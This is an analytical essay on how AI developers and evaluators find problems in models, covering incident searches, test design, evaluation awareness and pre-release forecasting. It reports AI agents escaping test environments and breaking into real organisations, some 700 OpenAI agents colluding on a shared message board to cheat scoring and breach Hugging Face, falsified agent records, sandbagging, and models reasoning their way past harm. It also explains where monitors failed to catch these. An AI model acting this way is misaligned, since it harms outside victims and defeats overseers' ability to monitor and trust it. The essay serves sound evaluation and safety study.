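Unlike flattery, which affected a great many conversations, some problems affect only a tiny share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, the minimum given in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in difficult test conversations.

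| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Good responses, earlier GPT-5 | Good responses, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of these people would have been in distress without it.

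The estimates are rough because such conversations are rare. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1,700 people, most of them by mistake. Experts also don't fully agree on what a good response is. The clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

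A small trial before launch would reveal very little about users who show signs of psychosis or mania. Among 10,000 participants, about seven would show such signs in a given week. The model could respond terribly to all seven without noticeably changing its average rating. Some of them might give a thumbs up to responses that agreed with their delusions.

A test written for the purpose works much better. About 1,000 test conversations were enough to expose a serious weakness in a model that people were already using. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the 27% in the table doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed three-quarters of the people in crisis. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm, but it didn't announce until October that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI could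 have written such tests earlier, though probably not as well, because it used data from real conversations to learn where the problems were.

### Anthropic's search of its test records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day or so, Anthropic found three incidents across six runs.

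In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests gave it access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. When Anthropic published its findings, it had managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

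The evidence had therefore been in the test records for up to three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular, the partner that built the tests, could have caught the problem earlier by checking for internet connections before starting, monitoring the runs, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If the runs were independent, the chance that a sample of 10,000 would contain no incident is:

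**(1 − 1/47,000)^10,000 ≈ 81%**

So a developer that reviewed 10,000 runs would probably have found nothing. By the rule of three, that result would have been compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, 14 times the rate Anthropic found.

But the runs weren't independent. Four of the six were repeats of a single test, and all four hit the same company. All the incidents also came from tests that one partner had built. Even a very large sample would have contained no incidents if it left out that partner's tests, and a much smaller sample of the faulty tests might well have contained one. If 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had the fault (an invented number), the incident rate among them would be 3 in 1,000. The figure of one in 47,000 therefore depends heavily on how often Anthropic ran a faulty test. Checking one run of every test for a working internet connection would probably have been more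 useful than reading thousands of runs at random.

Later experiments suggest that the situation was rare but that models often misbehave in it. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the incidents, did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the exercise was simulated. Even so, a developer would be badly wrong to take one in 47,000 as the chance of misbehaviour in such a situation.

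### The incident that the first search missed

The July count was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant records had missed some. In August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the missing records. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The corrected count, published in September, is four incidents in seven runs, all in tests from the same partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident,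 reported by the UK AI Security Institute from its own testing of Mythos 5, that is not included in this count.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate is a poor guide to how often incidents occur in cybersecurity tests, because such an incident couldn't have happened in a large share of the transcripts.

It is also hard to know how many incidents the wider search missed. It found all four that Anthropic already knew about, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still have a one-in-16 chance of doing that. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

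The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. In March, before either METR or Anthropic knew about it, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR added that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record may well have been accurate, since the January incident involved an earlier version in a test without the usual safeguards, but the incident would still have been relevant to METR's review.

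Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The change in explanation matters for prevention because sealing the test environment would fix an operational failure, but a reckless model could also cause trouble elsewhere.

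Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. When it replayed the July incidents through its monitoring systems, newly built monitors that can halt a run caught them reliably. Another system, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claims that the environment was simulated as true.

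The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies are legally required to report incidents only once they know about them. A company that never searches its records may therefore have nothing to report. Few developers could afford a search as large as Anthropic's, but the July review found three of the four incidents and was less than 1/3,000 the size.

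### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic began its search in response to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The agents had been using a shared system for installing software as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the attack as a story of missed warnings. The table gives the main dates from that report.

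| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message asking other agents for a file | None recorded |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board | Staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop |
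| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the shared system crash | OpenAI repaired the system, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None recorded |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
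| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation | OpenAI connected the two events, stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI made the connection when its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken some of them.

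Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another.

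Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and they tried to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but would produce information for the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed this behavior. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

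The agents also influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board before the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated for these reasons and then went ahead after another agent told it to. A few agents refused to take part.

The number of agents running at once also affects what a developer sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 would leave a message for others, and that most agents that found a message would reply. A developer that tests agents one at a time will occasionally see a message that nobody answers. If it runs 10,000 agents that share a system, the chance that none of them leaves a message is about 1 in 22,000. The developer could go from seeing nothing worrying to having a large group of cooperating agents without any change in the model.

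A test can reproduce part of this by giving one agent a message board with messages already on it. Anthropic tried this in a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version it had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This kind of test can measure whether an agent will follow a bad example, but it can't show whether hundreds of agents would start the bad behavior themselves.

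METR's account covers only dates that OpenAI chose, which excluded the messages in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they caught it making mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsified entries that METR found were small experiments, but they are a reason not to treat an AI agent's records as a complete account of what it did.

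OpenAI already had a check that might have stopped the attack. Its monitors read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because it is based on the monitors OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the attack. Alerts also help only if people understand them, and in June staff traced one to the right test but let the test continue.

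### Users, records and victims

Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery in about three days because it appeared in ordinary conversations and anyone could recognise it, but by then OpenAI had already released the update to the public. Complaints are also a poor way to find problems when few people are affected or when those affected don't realise anything is wrong, as when a chatbot has encouraged someone's delusions.

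Victims can expose an attack that the developer has missed, but only if they notice it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, largely with the help of its own AI tools. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing in up to three months. OpenAI's own systems raised the alert on 19 July, so it would probably have discovered its agents' role even if Hugging Face had stayed silent, but it was several days behind Hugging Face.

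A search of records can find incidents that no user or victim has noticed, but somebody has to decide to look. Anthropic had the records all along and began searching them only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found the January incident only because METR's investigation required it to gather more material. Both times, the search took much less time than the delay before it.

The developers could have caught all of these problems without more users. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before the launch, Anthropic had the transcripts, and OpenAI's security staff had seen the message board two weeks before the attack. Anthropic has urged other developers to review their own test records. A developer that hasn't done so may have reported no incidents only because nobody has looked for them.

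## Tests before release: what they establish and what they miss

Testers can exercise a capability themselves without waiting for users to do so. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 71 hacking exercises that each model attempted five times, for a total of 355 runs per model. If one conversation in 10,000 involved breaking into a computer, it would take 3.55 million conversations to exercise the ability that often.

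The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. A version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish. Nobody could have learned this from public usage data, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners.

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, so testers switch off safeguards, provide good tools and push the model to try hard. A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, so testers give it a chance to lie, cheat or break a rule in a setting that resembles real use. The results can differ, since a model that could easily break into a bank's computer systems might refuse every request to do so.

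### What success and failure prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability tests can establish only the minimum a model can do. If a model breaks into a test server, it can do at least that. If it fails, the testers may have written a poor prompt, chosen the wrong tools or stopped too early. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

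Sometimes the test is flawed. OpenAI found that SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems, could reject correct fixes because some of its checks were too specific. Results are also imprecise when a model makes only a few attempts. If it fails an exercise five times in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

A model's success on a test also needs interpretation, because the model may have cheated, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks don't come from a standard set.

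Researchers also worry that a model might recognise a dangerous-capability test and fail on purpose, known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such a model could reach the public with too few safeguards. One remedy is to train the model further on examples of the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can supply examples of an ability that no human has.

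*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) partly answers this objection. The researchers studied 11 fairly small models that had learned to hide an ability unless they saw a password, and recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance by adjusting the models' internal activity. An adjustment based on school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so testers may not need examples of the dangerous ability itself.

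But Le and colleagues knew that each model was hiding something, and the right adjustment depended on how that model had learned to hide it. Their method also can't bring out an ability that a model will gain only when someone gives it better tools. So Barnett and Thiergart are still right that a test that doesn't find a capability can't rule it out, though the result can be decent evidence that the capability is absent if the testers tried hard enough.

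How hard testers need to try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat. To judge the risk of misuse, they only need to get better results from the model than attackers could. They have some advantages, such as access to versions without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. The risk from a model acting on its own is harder to judge, because the model might use abilities that no human tester has found. None of these tests measures how much a model helps a beginner, which requires trials with people.

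### Risks that testers don't think of

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models to find out what they could do. The models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

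Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a stranger. The stranger refused the code, and AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, often enough for even a small behaviour test to detect. But AISI was testing something else, and it learned of the problem from its network security rather than from the models' scores. It then had to search about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

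Once AISI knew what to look for, it built a test for the behaviour within months. Barnett and Thiergart expect the right tests to become harder to think of in advance, because models learn from far more varied material than any person does and may be good at things that testers consider implausible.

### What models say and what they do

Test tasks can also differ from real work in ways that change the result. The simplest behaviour test is to describe a situation and ask the model what would be right. AISI's follow-up study measured how well such answers predict what a model does in the middle of a long task.

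Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, models periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model would have submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

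With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the additions had no effect on how often it continued the attack. With all 16, it continued in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 runs. That is still alarming, although the model might have obeyed more reliably if a user had given the order directly, as a user normally would.

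All the models in this comparison except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

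Someone who had only described the situation to Mythos 5 and asked about it would have expected it to leave the maintainer alone. Its answers showed that it could recognise the harm, but they didn't predict what it would do. A test of an agent therefore has to give the model a long task and record its actions. Answers are better evidence about an ordinary chatbot, because its answers are usually the behaviour that matters.

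Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it is not enough to catch every attack. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that flagged a run only when the reasoning stated that the model was doing something harmful would have missed many of the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Each exercise had a permitted target and began after several failed attempts to reach it.

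| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
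| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. OpenAI's two later models did so in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may be part of the explanation. A good result on a behaviour test can therefore no longer hold once the model's abilities improve.

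Even Opus 5.5, which made no attempts in 300 runs, may pose some risk. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of attempts is 1%. But those were three runs of each of 100 exercises, and if repeats of an exercise tend to turn out the same way, the bound is closer to 3%.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can bias a test in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation matters. It may also hide an ability or exploit the test to get a better score than it deserves.

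Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked them to judge which were which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the leading developers' model families, the newest model did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is from February, so current models are probably better.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice it unprompted. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behaviour test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of Claude's internal activity suggesting that it took about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark to be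 tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

This makes the improvement in the table hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. They may have become better behaved or just better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which.

GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, the model said its tool results were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that it sometimes used this claim to justify attacking outsiders, so it might attack less in a real network. But some of the faults it claimed to find in the simulation didn't exist. A model that too readily believes it is in a simulation could do real damage, as Mythos 5 nearly did in July.

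Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model says the situation is simulated. One bad action proves that a model will sometimes misbehave. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, even when repeated many times, because it may prove only that the model recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This asymmetry between good and bad behaviour resembles the one in capability tests.

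AISI's response to the July incident could make the problem worse. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This is clearly safer for people outside the test, but it makes testers more dependent on simulations, which models are getting better at recognising.

### Abilities that grow after the test

A model's score depends partly on how much computing it can use while working on a task. Testers usually set a limit in tokens, and they count a model that runs out as having failed. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit well above the usual level, let models submit repeated answers, and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long.

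On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points when the token limit increased from one million to ten million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, they rose by 11.9 points. Scores on a medical benchmark and two coding benchmarks barely changed. The gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so the averages are rough.

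The hacking exercises are more worrying because all ten models that AISI tested on them were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. These results don't show how well the models would do with 500 million, though an attacker with enough money could find out. Scores on the medical benchmark levelled off, which gives testers some reason to think that more computing wouldn't help there.

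The larger limit also helps more when the model gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 8.3 points when it wasn't. Hackers get this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails.

Newer models generally scored higher with large computing limits, so a test with a fixed, low limit will understate their capabilities more than it understated those of earlier models. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish how scores change with the amount of computing used, instead of a single score. Developers should also repeat their tests when they give an existing model better tools or a higher computing limit, since either change could unlock a capability.

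### How long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed

Long tests cost more, and evaluators may not be able to afford the ones they need. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how a tight budget would delay the discovery that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The simulation uses METR's data and assumes that time horizons double every seven months. It generates test results for the best model at the time, every three months from 2025 to 2030.

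An ideal test in this simulation covers everything from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. Bova found that a task that takes people twice as long also costs about twice as much to run. If the tasks are spread evenly over each doubling of length, the cost of the whole test is:

**total cost = k × (length of the longest task − length of the shortest task)**

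A task's length is the time a person would need to complete it, and k depends on how many tasks there are per doubling of length. The longest tasks account for most of the cost, so evaluators who run short of money drop those first. With a tenth of the ideal budget, they can afford tasks only about a tenth as long as the longest ones they need.

Bova compared two ways of estimating ability from the remaining tasks. One fits METR's curve to the results and reads off the 50% time horizon. The other, which is closer to usual practice, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with more weight on harder levels. The threshold was a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours, roughly seven times the horizon of the best models in November 2026.

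The lag is the median extra time the test takes to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, counting only the simulations in which it eventually detects the crossing. With the weighted score, Bova found substantial lags unless the budget was close to ideal, and the tighter the budget, the more likely the test was to miss the crossing. Without the hardest tasks, even an excellent result may leave the score below the threshold. Bova found no such lag with METR's curve, because the pattern of success on shorter tasks also provides information about longer ones.

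This is a good argument for recording how difficult each task is, but the simulation favors METR's method. It generates results from the same kind of curve that the method fits, and gives every model's curve the same steepness, although Bova noticed that steepness varies quite a lot between real models. It also leaves out weak prompting and poor tools, which would delay detection under either method.

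AI progress has been faster than Bova assumed. If, because of a small budget, testers didn't notice that a model had crossed the threshold until time horizons had doubled once more, the delay would be seven months in the simulation but 3.6 months at the rate METR reported in November. The model would be equally far past the threshold in both cases, but at the faster rate regulators would have about half as long to catch up.

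### Which proposals would help

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI site that gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, proposes several improvements. The most useful for finding unused abilities is to test models throughout their life cycle. The post recommends this mainly to catch differences between the laboratory and real use, but repeated tests would also catch abilities that appear when a model gets new tools. For models that stay inside a company, the tests would have to begin before staff start using the model widely.

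The post also recommends different tests for companies that build models and companies that build products on them. This would help too, because a product can give a model tools that the model's developer never tested it with. More qualified examiners would make a failure to find an ability more informative, since skilled people are more likely to find one that exists.

Adapting tests to different languages and cultures would mostly improve the evidence about what people already do with AI. Consulting industry, governments, academics and civil society might turn up a risk that the testers have missed, though a slow consultation could easily fail to keep up with new models.

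None of the proposals covers models that recognise tests, or who should pay for the longest and most expensive tests. Access is also uncertain, because the US government's testing body has only voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Evaluators would probably learn more about unused abilities from rerunning the hacking exercises, with a much higher limit, than from adding more benchmarks, since AISI already has the exercises and knows that the scores were still rising.

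## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Testers can write tests only for problems they have thought of, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI has tried to get around both difficulties by reusing people's conversations with its earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after three releases.

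### How the method works

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to check a rental contract. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, researchers delete GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, then have GPT-5.4 write a new reply. They do this with a large random sample of conversations so that the mix of requests matches real use.

The researchers then run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. They add anything it finds to their list of known problems and settle the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each problem. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the researchers expect the same rate in real use. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to see how far off the forecast was.

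Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They used the GPT-5 conversations only as starting points, so they made 60 forecasts, one per category for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

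The conversations came from users who let OpenAI learn from their data. The sample left out business accounts, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore cover ordinary chat and provide little evidence about the long agent tasks that worry evaluators most.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's usual test for harmful content consists of past conversations in which its models misbehaved. OpenAI made this test difficult on purpose, so a model's failure rate on it is much higher than in ordinary use. The test can still suggest whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

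Williams and colleagues checked how often each method predicted the direction of change, counting only cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that the usual test covers, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The 54% slightly understates how well the usual test performed. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the test seven. But the three misses also showed a real weakness, because the rate of extremist content did change each time and the test couldn't detect it.

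The simulation also forecasts rates, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough for many decisions, since rates across the categories ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies.

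### Where they failed

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than this forecast. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Closer forecast |
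|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

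Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is q, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is:

**−[K × ln q + (N − K) × ln(1 − q)] ÷ N**

Lower scores are better. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. A statistical test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

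The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. This category accounts for nearly 90% of the amount by which the simulation did worse than the no-change forecast.

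OpenAI argues that forecasts matter most when a rate changes a lot. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in eight. But this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, so a developer using the simulation would also have relied on its forecasts for the other nine, where it came closer in only three.

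Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind, but not made entirely in advance.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than no change? | Better than the usual test? |
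|---|---|---|
| Registered in March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Registered in April, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April forecasts, after correcting errors in the comparison data | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

By the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, the forecasts made before the release beat neither alternative. The corrected forecasts in the last row narrowly beat the usual test, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and don't treat that result as confirmed. With only nine categories, even a considerably better method might not have reached the threshold.

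The evidence that replaying conversations can reveal new problems is also thin. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it in the simulated replies before the release. This is one encouraging case, but the behaviour was fairly common and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the search. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new.

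### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after its release. Since these contained the requests users had actually made of the model, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation.

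Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

This is good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the finding comes from two similar chatbots released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the method works when models' abilities change suddenly.

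An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement, either. The same grader judges the simulated and real replies, so if it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast rate. Many of the graders also rely on the model's private reasoning, and would work less well if that reasoning no longer included the model's intentions.

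The method also replaces only one reply at a time. Preliminary experiments with longer simulations didn't improve the forecasts much. Still, a model that gradually draws someone into a delusion over 50 replies would be hard to catch this way, because the old model wrote the first 49.

### Whether models notice the simulation

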